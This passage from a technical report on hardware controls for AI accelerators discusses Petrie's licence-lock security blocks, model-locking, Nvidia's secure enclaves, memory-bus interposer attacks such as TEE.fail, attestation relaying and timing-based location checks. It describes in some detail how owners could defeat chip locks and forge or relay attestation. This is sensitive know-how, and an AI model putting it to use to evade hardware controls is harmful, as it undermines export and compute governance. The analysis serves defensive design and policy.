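Doubling the length of the secret therefore strengthens the lock more than any of the delays. The number of blocks makes less difference, because an owner can attack them all at once. If guessing a block's licence takes 41 days on average, the last of 10,000 blocks would unlock after about 400 days. The owner would then have one month's use of the chip, because each block needs another licence the following month. The owner could start guessing later months' licences for blocks that unlocked early, but the average block would still need 41 days of guessing for every month of work.

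### Does the attacker have to win everywhere?

Defending a computer is usually harder than attacking it, because the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie argues that spreading thousands of blocks through the chip reverses this, because an attacker has to get past all of them without damaging the useful circuits beside them.

The argument for spreading the lock is strongest against circuit editing. Opening one block with an ion beam leaves the others locked, so an attacker has to repeat the edit across the chip. If each edit took an hour, a chip that needed 10,000 edits would occupy one machine for more than a year. Other attacks don't have to proceed block by block, and against them the argument depends on the assumptions that the blocks fail independently, that no useful path through the chip avoids them, and that they share no design flaw.

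#### Independent failure

Suppose an attack has a 99% chance of defeating any one block. If the blocks fail independently, the chance of defeating 1,000 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With 10,000 blocks it is about 1 in 10⁴³. But if there is also a 5% chance that a single weakness defeats every block at once, the attacker's overall chance can't fall below 5%, however many blocks the designer adds.

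Independent blocks don't always multiply the attacker's work. A block that wrongly accepts a licence keeps its allowance until the power goes off or the allowance runs out, so the attacker can fool different blocks at different times. If each attempt disturbs the whole chip and has a 1% chance of fooling each block, it would take about 970 attempts, on average, for every one of 10,000 blocks to accept a false licence at least once.

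Losing the allowances already won prevents this. If each attempt also had a 1% chance of crashing the chip, which resets every allowance to zero, only about one run in 10,000 would reach the end. With a 10% chance of a crash, it would be about one in 10³⁵. Petrie also proposes glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance, and random delays so that the blocks don't all check their licences together. Making blocks reset easily when disturbed therefore helps more than adding blocks, but it also stops an honest owner's chip more often when the power supply is poor.

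Random number generators are a likely source of shared failure. Petrie's generator uses ring oscillators, loops of logic gates that switch back and forth with tiny, unpredictable variations in timing. Each block has its own generator, but they all draw on the chip's power supply. Markettos and Moore (2009), in *The Frequency Injection Attack on Ring-Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generators*, showed that a signal added to the power supply could make such oscillators synchronise with it, removing their random variation. On a secure microcontroller, this cut the number of possible keys from 2⁶⁴ to 3,300. They also attacked a payment card issued in 2004.

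If interference left every block choosing among the same 3,300 nonces, the licences from one ordinary round of approvals for one chip would cover about 95% of them. The owner could reuse those licences on any chip with the same public key. Adding a block ID to each licence would prevent the owner from sharing licences between blocks, but the randomness would still be weak. After a year of twice-daily licences, a block's own saved licences would still cover about one nonce in five.

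Petrie's protection combines several sources of randomness, so that an attacker has to bias all of them. Several ring oscillators side by side may not be enough. *Electromagnetic Attacks on Ring Oscillator-Based True Random Number Generator* describes experiments in which a local electromagnetic field strongly affected a generator with fifty of them, without contact. The sources would have to work on different physical principles, or the block would have to combine its random number with a counter that never repeats. Nobody has published a test of either attack on Petrie's block.

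#### No way round

An owner who can't unlock a block may be able to run the work elsewhere on the chip, which Petrie calls an execution bypass. Owners of the CMP 170HX mining card did something similar when they replaced its slowed instruction with two others. To prevent such bypasses, Petrie proposes auditing a chip's layout until every path for calculation and data passes through several blocks.

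Accelerators also don't need all their processing units. Nvidia sells chips with some switched off, and the software uses the rest. If each security block guards only its own processing unit, an attacker who defeats a tenth of the blocks can use a tenth of the chip, and can stop when defeating more would cost too much. Petrie writes in the paper's introduction that an attacker must defeat every block, but in the description of the design that the attacker must defeat a majority. For the lock to be close to all or nothing, the blocks have to guard things that every processing unit shares, such as the routes to memory.

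If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would lose at least one. A maker could design the chip to keep working with a few dead blocks, but an attacker could then leave a few blocks undefeated too. Petrie expects makers to manage the reliability risk with the methods they already use for other repeated circuits.

#### No common flaw

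If a circuit is copied ten thousand times, any mistake in it is in every copy. If the counter misbehaves for one unusual licence, or the signature check accepts a malformed one, every block has the fault and the attack becomes scalable. The same is true of a backdoor inserted at the factory. Petrie suggests making several physical layouts from one logical design, but this protects only against layout mistakes, since a logical error would be in all of them.

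Using different kinds of block gives better protection, because an owner would have to break every kind, provided each guards something the chip can't run without. But the designer then has to verify several circuits instead of one, and a serious bug in any of them could stop honest owners' chips from working.

A security block does one small job and runs no firmware, so engineers can examine it far more thoroughly than Nvidia's security coprocessor, the source of the software breaks on the mining card and the GeForce cards. Makers would still have to allow this, and hardware-security academics consulted for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that companies rarely ask leading laboratories to stress-test their products. One expert said that the security community had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module, a device built to protect keys, that it had got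 hold of. That is one person's account, but it is a reason not to assume that a design is sound because specialists made it.

According to the same study, when the security features sit on the chip that does the AI work, strengthening them may mean delaying or redesigning the whole chip. A maker that finds a flaw late in the design would therefore be under pressure to ship the chip anyway, and it can't change the circuits afterwards.

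### Room for defences

Ansari doubted that circuits as small as Petrie's 40,000 transistors had room for defences. He would add glitch detectors, constant-time cryptography and masking.

The objection applies less to the main version, which needs only the glitch detectors because it has no secret to protect. The AES version needs all three. *The Security Evaluation of an Efficient Lightweight AES Accelerator* (Aljuffri, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared a small AES circuit with a masked version and found that masking improved resistance but doubled the area. The block would also need its own small generator to supply the random numbers that masking uses. Designers can reduce the area, delay or random numbers that masking requires, but improving one often makes the others worse (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Compact and Low Latency First-Order AES Implementations with Low Randomness*).

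Petrie's figure for the AES version also looks wrong. He gives 20 square microns for a protected AES circuit made with 40-nanometre technology. Lan, of Singapore's Institute of Microelectronics, reports that a very compact AES circuit the institute made with the same technology occupies 1,800 square microns, 90 times as much.

These defences would still take up little of the chip, however. If masking doubled Lan's circuit to 3,600 square microns, 10,000 copies would cover 36 square millimetres, about 4% of an H100. Adjusting for the much smaller transistors on a modern chip brings the share well below 1%, as Petrie concluded. In the main version, doubling every block would raise the blocks' share of the transistors from 0.5% to 1%. Ansari is probably right that a well-defended block would exceed 40,000 transistors, but blocks several times larger would still take up only a small share of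 the chip.

The greater difficulty is in the design work, where engineers have to place thousands of extra circuits among the busiest parts of the chip without delaying the signals there. Ansari also points out that the blocks are exposed across the whole chip, with no single protective boundary around them. Nobody has yet manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack, so it is unknown how well a real block would resist one.

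### Locks that tie a model to a chip

Logic locking is an older technique that is easy to confuse with Petrie's. A designer adds gates to a circuit so that it works correctly only with a secret key, a string of bits that the designer loads into each chip after manufacture. The usual aim is to prevent a factory from copying the design or selling extra chips. Once the key is loaded, the chip works indefinitely, so the buyer has no licence to renew.

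*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) applies the idea to AI models. It is meant for companies that want to give customers a copy of a model without letting them pass it on. The customer receives all the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but they produce sensible output only on an accelerator that holds the right key.

Locking a few random parts of a large model achieves little, because the model tolerates a lot of damage. Li and colleagues cite a study that removed a quarter of the layers of the language model Llama2-13B with only a slight loss of performance. They therefore looked for the neurons that feed a model's outliers, a few unusually large values on which its output depends heavily. LLA mixes the signals from these neurons so that no single one reveals the key, and stores the weights of the next step to match a shuffled order of the signals. A small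 switching network in the accelerator, controlled by the key, puts the signals in that order, so a wrong key pairs them with the wrong weights.

In tests on four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, the wrong key made every model unusable. An earlier method, which reversed the sign of some signals, caused only slight damage in most of the same tests. Protecting 2,048 neurons took 7,168 key bits and added less than 0.1% to the computation.

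Li and colleagues then attacked the lock using the full set of weights and a working copy of the model for comparison. The best attack returned at most 86% of 256 protected neurons to their correct positions, and at most 38% of 8,192. When they replaced the shuffle with the older sign reversal, the same kind of attack recovered the entire key for one of the models. Each attack ran for at most two hours on a workstation with a single graphics card, so the results don't show how well the lock would resist a company with a cluster and several months.

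LLA also assumes that the attacker can't read the key from the chip, though a determined owner would probably try that first. If the company sends the same file to every customer, their accelerators must all hold the same key, and one customer who extracted it could unlock the model for everyone. Li and colleagues say that the way the lock handles data makes probing and side channels ineffective, but they tested only attacks on the model's mathematics. They also concede that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the locked part of the model by imitating its output.

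LLA restricts only what a customer can do with one company's model. When the accelerator runs any other model, the switching network passes the signals through in their original order. Petrie's blocks can stop the chip, but they count operations without regard to which model is running. As future work, Petrie suggests licences that permit computation only with particular model weights. The blocks would then have to identify the weights as well as count operations, which needs circuits that his 40,000 transistors don't include.

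## Secure enclaves on AI chips

Petrie's security blocks exist only as a design, but Nvidia has sold data-centre accelerators with a secure enclave since the H100. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or change. It uses several parts that a lock also needs, including secure boot and a private key unique to each chip, but its designers built it to resist a different attacker than a lock must.

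### Whom an enclave protects

A hospital that analyses patient records on rented computers normally has to trust the cloud company, whose administrators can read anything in the machines' memory. Chip makers designed enclaves to remove most of the need for that trust. The hospital's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, a computer simulated in software whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the cloud company never receives. Before sending any records, the hospital requests an attestation report to check that the processor is genuine and correctly set up. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. An older Intel technology, SGX, isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

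An enclave that enforces a lock on an AI chip has to protect a rule from the chip's owner, who is usually both operator and customer and would rather not obey it. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026), a study of how to explain enclaves to non-experts, reproduces a Wikipedia definition that allows for this case, in which the party kept out "may also be the computer owner itself", as in some copy-protection schemes. A regulator that wants to block work on a chip has much the same problem as a film studio that wants to block copying on a player.

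An enclave fails if its user's data leaks, even if the machine keeps running, whereas a licence lock fails if the chip runs without permission. Confidential computing, the industry's name for work done in enclaves, does not guarantee that the machine will stay available, because whoever controls the power can switch it off. A licence lock doesn't need that guarantee, since a chip cut off from its licences stops running.

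### How an H100 starts

Nvidia has published little about how its enclave works internally. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the H100's version from patents, open-source driver code and their own recordings of what the driver sends to the chip. Their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), appeared at the MLSys conference in 2026.

Three small processors inside the GPU do most of the security work:

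- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware of the next one.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and agrees encryption keys with the driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected part of the GPU's memory, signs attestation reports, and checks or decrypts incoming data and commands.

On some boards, the CEC, the separate security chip that Nvidia's H100 product brief mentions, comes before all three. Both the CEC and a program fixed in the FSP's silicon check the FSP's firmware. An owner could tamper with the CEC, which sits outside the GPU, but would still have to get past the FSP's check inside.

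The GSP's firmware comes with the driver and starts in ordinary computer memory, where the owner could alter it. The FSP therefore copies the first piece of the firmware and checks Nvidia's signature before letting it run. That piece then loads and checks the rest. SEC2 starts last, according to an Nvidia engineer's post on the company's forum, but this step isn't visible from outside the GPU.

Nvidia has given conflicting accounts of which processor handles attestation. It named the FSP in a 2023 talk and SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to a customer, who has to trust both. It would matter more to the designer of a lock, because a firmware mistake in any processor that can use the chip's private key might expose the key.

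The driver carries the GSP's firmware, so an owner who chooses a driver also chooses the firmware. The same freedom let GeForce owners go back to a flawed release. The NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software rollback among the attacks that confidential computing defends against. A customer can also refuse to use a GPU whose attestation report shows old firmware. But an owner who wants the old firmware has no reason to refuse it, so a lock would need someone else to check the report.

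### The encrypted link

In confidential mode, the GPU works with a confidential virtual machine on the computer's Intel or AMD processor. Neither can read the other's protected memory directly, so the sender encrypts the data and puts it in a shared buffer, which anyone who controls the computer can see, and the receiver fetches and decrypts it.

Besides a key, the encryption uses a value that changes with every message. Without this value, a repeated message would look the same each time it crossed the connection, which Nertney and Mandakolathur call "unacceptable" because it would help an attacker learn about the system. The changing value also makes the receiver reject old messages that someone resends. Gu and colleagues found 44 separate keys on one H100, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out.

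A firewall blocks most of the computer's other routes into the GPU. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the main address range through which a computer reaches the H100's control registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of them returned a nonzero value. With it on, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, and Nvidia has not documented their purpose. The test covered reads but not writes, and writable registers let Pry override the fuses on the CMP 170HX.

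The link itself had gaps:

- The GSP's commands were encrypted, but the labels around them were not. An attacker who controlled the computer could see which commands were in progress, and could possibly make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them.
- SEC2 can decrypt but cannot encrypt. The signals that report its finished work therefore travelled unprotected, and an attacker could alter them.
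- Large transfers to and from the GSP took visibly longer than small ones, which could reveal the size of a transfer.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the labels and evening out the timing. They could not assess the link that ordinary AI programs use, because its software is closed-source. None of their findings gave an attacker the GPU's keys or the contents of its protected memory.

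### What a lock could reuse

Signed firmware is as useful for a lock as for a hospital that uses the chip, because the check is the same whoever owns the machine. Nvidia also writes a different private key into the fuses of each GPU at the factory, and only SEC2 can read it. A licence issuer could use reports that depend on that key to confirm which chip a request comes from and what firmware that chip runs.

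The firewall is useful only if it is always on. At present, the operator chooses whether to turn on confidential mode, which activates the firewall and disables the chip's debugging port from the next reset. An owner who wanted to attack a lock would leave the mode off and keep access to the registers and the port. Nvidia could make both protections permanent, but data-centre staff use some of those registers to manage and repair their machines.

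Encrypting the link does much less to protect a lock, because the owner of a locked chip controls the virtual machine at the other end and so has the keys. A licence sent over the link would still need its own signature and nonce. The finding about skipped commands also suggests that a lock should not rely on a driver command to stop the chip, because the owner could block the command. Petrie's designs avoid this problem because the chip stops by default.

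Nvidia's system already has a step like a licence check. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks all work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after its attestation report has passed. But the user sets that mark and can do so by hand, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025). This suits a hospital that wants to avoid sending records to a fake GPU. For a lock, a regulator would have to approve the GPU, and the GPU's own firmware would have to enforce that approval, because an owner can modify the driver.

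### Which physical attacks Nvidia excludes

Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can control the operating system and the software that runs the virtual machines, watch and alter traffic between the processor and the GPU, install other firmware on the GPU, and unplug it. Their threat model excludes opening the GPU's package to probe the wiring or memory inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. These obstacles deter a thief with one GPU more than an owner with thousands.

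Nertney and Mandakolathur treat "basic" physical attacks as in scope and "sophisticated" ones as out of scope. Their example of a basic attack is the use of interposers, devices inserted into a connection to observe or alter what passes through it. Nvidia aims to prevent interposers from leaking data from the link to the GPU or from the computer's main memory. However, the white paper leaves the protection of main memory to Intel and AMD, which make the processors and their memory encryption.

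### From the H100 to Blackwell

Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, closes one large gap. The B200 is its equivalent data-centre accelerator.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory inside the GPU package | Not encrypted while in use | Nvidia's 2025 documents mention no encryption |
| NVLink, the fast links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link to the host computer | Software encryption through a shared buffer | The same in 2026 tests; the chip also supports faster encryption built into the link |

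Sources differ on the first row. Nvidia's release notes mention memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a server card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, where an interposer could reach them more easily. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data on the B200 as encrypted in GPU memory too, but it measures speed and does not check any security claim. Gu and colleagues, writing about GPUs in general, say that data must be readable in GPU memory for the GPU to work on it.

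One proposal in Ansari's survey relies on pre-authorised groups of chips. Encrypted NVLink could enforce these groups if the GPUs' own firmware controlled which other chips they could share keys with, because two chips have to share a key before they can exchange encrypted data. However, Nvidia's encryption is meant to hide the traffic from the operator, and an owner can turn it off with the rest of confidential mode.

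#### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Protection slowed answers to users' requests by 1% to 3% with well-tuned software, and by 34% to 39% with an untuned version of a common program on a single GPU. It slowed training on all eight GPUs by 10% to 13%.

Most of the performance penalty before tuning came from delays in sending work to the GPU, whose calculations were no slower. Encryption raises the delay for each piece of work the processor sends from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In one test, the software sent about 185 pieces for each step of a model's answer, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the pieces into one submission removed nearly all of the delay.

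Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange results over NVLink. Encryption cut the bandwidth of those links by 11% to 18%, depending on the kind of transfer, and roughly quadrupled the delay on small messages. Nvidia warned in 2025 that one version of its communication software could cause slowdowns of up to 10% on the H100, whose links between GPUs are not encrypted, and told users to install the next version.

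A licence lock would avoid most of this overhead because it doesn't need to encrypt data, but a lock that required approval for every job would still add some. El-Hadedy's gate added a similar delay to each job, so software that sent a GPU hundreds of small jobs per step would slow down in the same way unless the jobs were bundled.

### Reading the memory bus

Most of a server's memory is on separate modules that plug into the motherboard, and everything the processor stores there crosses exposed electrical connections called the memory bus. In 2025, two research groups published three attacks that used interposers on this bus to extract secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves. One group developed WireTap and then extended it into TEE.fail.

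| Attack | Memory type | Cost of the equipment | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4, the older type | Under €50 | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A signing key for Intel SGX attestation, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the current type | Under $1,000 | Intel's certification key for a machine, in about 15 minutes, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

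KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed Battering RAM, gives the price of its module and says an attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. The times in the table come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by someone who works at the blockchain company Ritual. Earlier research put the cost of observing a memory bus at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues did it with second-hand parts for less than a hundredth of that, and judged it within reach of hobbyists.

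#### Why encryption did not help

The processors encrypted everything that crossed the bus, so the interposers saw only scrambled data. The weakness was that the encryption was deterministic. The scrambled value, or ciphertext, depended on three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus twice. An attacker can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognise it and build up a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which value.

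Recognising ciphertexts is enough to recover a key from some programs. Software that signs a message often uses a secret number, a few bits at a time, to look up entries in a table. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries. An attacker who can recognise the ciphertexts of those entries learns four bits of the secret each time the program reads one, so 64 look-ups reveal a 256-bit number. TEE.fail recovered Intel's key from a single signing operation.

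Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys even from the constant-time code of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in a virtual machine on one of AMD's newest server processors. AMD had added a feature to that generation that hides ciphertext from the software running the virtual machines, but it doesn't hide ciphertext from a device on the bus.

Battering RAM exploited the same property differently. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the Battering RAM interposer mapped several memory addresses to one physical location, so the attacker could reach protected data through an address that the processor treated as ordinary.

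Intel's earlier enclaves on consumer processors resisted these attacks because the encryption also mixed in a value that changed on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The server versions also lost their protection against replay, so a usage meter kept in such memory would be vulnerable to replay, like one kept in flash memory.

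### A GPU report from another computer

Each Intel machine has its own certification key, which is used to certify the key that signs the machine's attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With it, they could certify their own signing key and produce reports for a virtual machine with no protection. In one test, a report full of nonsense values passed at Intel's highest trust level.

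This also undermined Nvidia's enclave, although nobody had touched the GPU. The software that checks a GPU's report runs inside the confidential virtual machine, and the remote customer relies on the Intel or AMD report to confirm that this software is genuine. By forging that report, Chuang and colleagues gained control of the checking software. They presented an authentic Nvidia report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own GPU. They then ran two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, without any enclave protection while passing the Nvidia check.

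TEE.fail therefore broke the processor beside the GPU, but not the GPU itself. The GPU's report carried a valid signature, made with keys that depend on its own fused key, which stayed secret. The report described a different machine, but the check these applications used did not detect this. The next section covers how attestation schemes can guard against such substitution.

An on-chip licence lock would have survived the attack if the GPU checked its own licences, because an owner who borrowed another chip's report would still need a licence with their own GPU's ID. A lock that left the decision to software in a confidential virtual machine would have failed, since the owner could forge that machine's report. A usage meter or location check that ran there would have failed for the same reason. Confidential virtual machines are attractive for such software because developers can write and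 update it without changing the GPU.

The systems the researchers attacked are also closer to the situation of an on-chip lock than an ordinary cloud is. Several were blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server if its attestation report passed, so they relied on enclaves to control strangers who held the hardware and could profit from cheating. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of one such network, Secret Network, and obtained the secret that the members' enclaves share. The team recommended that such networks require some further permission to join. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues showed how the operator of a machine in BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could trade ahead of users undetected.

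### The makers' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published the day the attack became public, states that Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that both companies responded the same way to the two earlier DDR4 attacks.

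Nvidia does not seem to have replied publicly to TEE.fail. It had promised more than its partners did, since its white paper, updated two months earlier, listed interposers on main memory among the basic attacks that confidential computing should withstand. The white paper also called it unacceptable for repeated messages to look identical on the link to the GPU, but the processors at the other end of that link stored the same data in memory with this weakness.

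The exclusion is reasonable for these companies' business. Large cloud companies protect their data centres with guards, cameras and biometric checks, and an intruder would need to reach a particular server unnoticed to fit an interposer. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing until 2025, called it a bad idea to assume that the host is an enemy. In remarks quoted in the Ritual employee's post, she said the technology's real use is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

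An on-chip lock has to resist the chip's owner, who also controls its physical security. The owner can open the server, spend a week on the attack and hire specialists. No chip maker promises that its enclave will withstand such an attack.

### Repairs and a newer attack

No update can fix the memory encryption in processors already sold. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the encryption circuits with microcode, the processor's updatable instructions. New hardware could again include in the encryption a value that changes on every write, but would have to do so for a terabyte of memory without slowing the machine too much. As of September 2026, *TEE Anchor* called waiting for such a fix unrealistic and noted that Intel had already discontinued the resistant consumer version, partly for performance reasons.

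Remedies in development instead identify who has the machine. Some blockchain projects now accept only servers in known cloud data centres, or only listed processors that they believe are in safe places. Intel has published a standard, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets a data-centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The software tools for it were not yet available when the Ritual employee wrote.

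Endorsements like these help a customer who trusts the operator more than they would trust a stranger, but they can't stop the operator from removing a lock. A regulator could still make limited use of them by granting licences only for machines held by companies it trusts, but smuggled chips would have no such company to vouch for them.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described an interposer-free attack on the enclaves of EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. A flaw in how the processor's security coprocessor decrypted its firmware let the researchers run their own code on it using only software. A second flaw, in the circuit that controls access to the fuses, then let them read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

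The chip derives a different key for each version of its firmware, so that a machine running old, flawed firmware can't pass as an updated one. But anyone who has the seed can derive the key for any version. Even if AMD fixed the first flaw in later firmware, a chip whose seed someone had already taken could still produce a report showing the fix.

This attack is a better guide than TEE.fail to how someone might extract an Nvidia GPU's own key. The memory-bus attacks depended on memory modules that anyone can unplug, while an H100's main memory is inside the package and its private key is in fuses that only SEC2 can read. The AMD seed was also in fuses, protected by a security coprocessor, and the attack extracted it by exploiting mistakes in that protection. Pry's attack on the CMP 170HX also went through a security coprocessor.

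An owner who obtained a GPU's own key could forge a report that the chip was running the latest firmware or had used up its earlier licences. They still could not create a valid licence, because the regulator's private key is not on the chip.

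## Attestation and location checks

A regulator that issues licences may never see the chips it licenses, so it has to judge from messages whether a request comes from a real accelerator whose lock still works. Attestation lets a chip produce messages that its owner can't easily fake. A location check times a similar exchange of messages to estimate where the chip is.

### From the factory key to a signed report

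Gu and colleagues traced the process on an Nvidia H100:

1. At the factory, Nvidia fuses a secret device key into the GPU and signs a certificate, a statement that the matching public key belongs to this GPU.
2. At start-up, the GPU computes a hash of its firmware, a short string of digits that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. It mixes the hash with its fused secret to derive a second key, the attestation key.
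3. The GPU uses its device key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
4. A verifier, the program that checks the GPU, sends a nonce.
5. The GPU returns a report with the nonce and 64 records, each holding the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. It signs the report with the attestation key.
6. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It then compares the 64 records with reference values that Nvidia publishes, and a single mismatch fails the GPU.

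The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because an owner could have replaced the one in the driver. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates have been revoked, since Nvidia could revoke the certificate of a GPU whose key had been stolen. Each report includes a nonce, a number used only once. Without it, an owner could record a report from an intact chip, break the lock and keep sending the recording.

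Because the attestation key depends on the firmware, a key leaked from a flawed version is useless for a chip with patched firmware. This protection fails if the fused secret itself leaks, as happened with AMD's Milan processors.

### What a lock needs in the report

A licence issuer needs to know more than whether the chip is genuine and its firmware current.

| Item in the report | What the issuer learns | What an owner could do without it |
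|---|---|---|
| Chip ID and nonce | Which chip made the report, and that the report is new | Send an old report, or one from another chip |
| Firmware version and rollback counter | That the firmware is current and the chip can't load an older version | Update, pass the check, then return to a flawed release |
| Number of licences used | How many unused licences the owner holds | Stockpile licences |
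| Tamper status | Whether glitch detectors or other sensors have triggered | Keep attacking the chip without anyone outside knowing |

Nvidia's format suits firmware, which is identical on every GPU of a model, so one list of reference hashes covers them all. The count of used licences differs from chip to chip, so the report would have to include it as a number. The issuer could then subtract the count from the number of licences it had issued to find how many the owner had in reserve.

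Reporting the rollback counter helps only if the counter is secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concluded that the H100's current rollback protection is probably not secure enough, so new chips might be needed.

### Three claims in one report

Proving that an approved chip is doing the work means establishing three separate claims: the chip is genuine, it is in an approved state, and it is the chip doing the work. A different attack defeats each claim, and a valid attestation report alone does not prove all three.

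Anyone who has a GPU's device key can sign attestation reports on a computer with no GPU in it, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the chip is genuine if the key has been stolen. Nvidia can revoke the key's certificate, but only after it learns of the theft, and a careful thief gives it little reason to suspect one. If every chip has its own key, an owner who wants to fake a thousand GPUs has to steal a thousand keys, because reusing a key would make the same identity appear in several machines at once.

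The claim about the chip's state is unreliable if the signed firmware has a flaw. Pry's attack on the CMP 170HX used a mistake in code that Nvidia had signed. On a GPU that supports attestation, a similar attack might leave all 64 records correct, because the hashes describe the firmware the chip loaded and the attacker takes control afterwards. An attacker who controlled the right security processor might even choose what the chip signs. The issuer can raise the minimum version once a fix exists, but until someone reports the flaw, a passing report gives false reassurance.

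An attacker can mislead a verifier about which chip is doing the work by relaying an attestation report from a compliant GPU elsewhere. This requires only access to that GPU, not its key or a flaw in its firmware. TEE.fail used this method to get past Nvidia's check.

The usual defence against a relayed attestation report is to tie the report to the connection. The GPU creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its report, and the customer encrypts the work with that key. A GPU in another building could still supply the report, but then only that GPU could read the work. This works only if the encrypted connection runs all the way from the customer to the GPU. On the H100, the GPU's encrypted link ends in the confidential virtual machine on the host, so an attacker who can fake that virtual machine can still intercept the work.

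A relayed report doesn't unlock a chip that checks its own licences, but it could still mislead a regulator checking what a site is running. An owner could leave 1,000 compliant GPUs idle to answer every check while 1,000 unlocked ones did the training. To detect this, the regulator would need an independent estimate of how many GPUs the site has.

### From a failed report to a halt

Failing an attestation check does not disable the chip. Nvidia's monitoring service, for example, shows a pass or fail on a dashboard, and a GPU that fails can keep computing.

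With expiring licences, a failed attestation check can stop the chip. The owner sends a fresh report with each licence application, and the issuer checks it before signing the licence. If the report shows old firmware, a triggered sensor or too many unused licences, the issuer refuses, and the chip stops when its current allowance and any reserve of unused licences run out. If the issuer requires an empty reserve with each application, the longest delay is about one licence period.

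This works only while the lock works. If an owner bypassed the licence check, the issuer might notice that the chip had stopped applying for licences, but chips that fail or go into storage also stop applying. A cautious owner could also keep applying for licences the chip no longer needed. Attestation is therefore most useful before anyone has exploited a flaw.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former chip designer, wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act requires only tracking. Foster now plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

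### Timing the answer

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a server sends a challenge and the answer arrives *t* milliseconds later, the signal has made the trip twice, so

distance ≤ ½ × *t* × 200 km

A 10-millisecond round trip between a server and the chip puts the chip within about 1,000 km of that server. Several servers at known places, usually called landmarks, each give a circle, and the chip must be inside all of them. The radius of each circle is always larger than the chip's true distance, because cables don't run straight, routers delay traffic and the chip takes time to sign its answer, which adds 100 km per millisecond.

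The owner can make the circles larger by delaying the answer, but can't make them smaller. So a slow reply to a server in Shanghai is no evidence that the chip is outside China. A useful rule has to require a quick reply to a server near the approved site, with a time limit that depends on how far the server is from China. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so a reply to a Singapore server within 19 milliseconds would be enough. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under 1.4 milliseconds.

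An owner could move a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing and leave a small computer behind to answer location checks in its place. The small computer would receive each challenge promptly but couldn't sign it without the chip's key. If it forwarded the challenge to Beijing, the signed answer would come back at least 43 milliseconds later. This deception works only if the small computer has the chip's key, or if the check doesn't require a signature that only that chip can make.

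*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that an owner could shorten the delay with private fibre and fast connections, and so make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This is a danger if the verifier estimates distance from typical internet delays, which a private line can beat, but not if it uses the maximum speed of a signal. That maximum depends on the medium, since radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre. If the owner could build a radio link, the safe bound for a 10-millisecond round trip is 1,500 km. An attacker who controls a landmark can also report false times.

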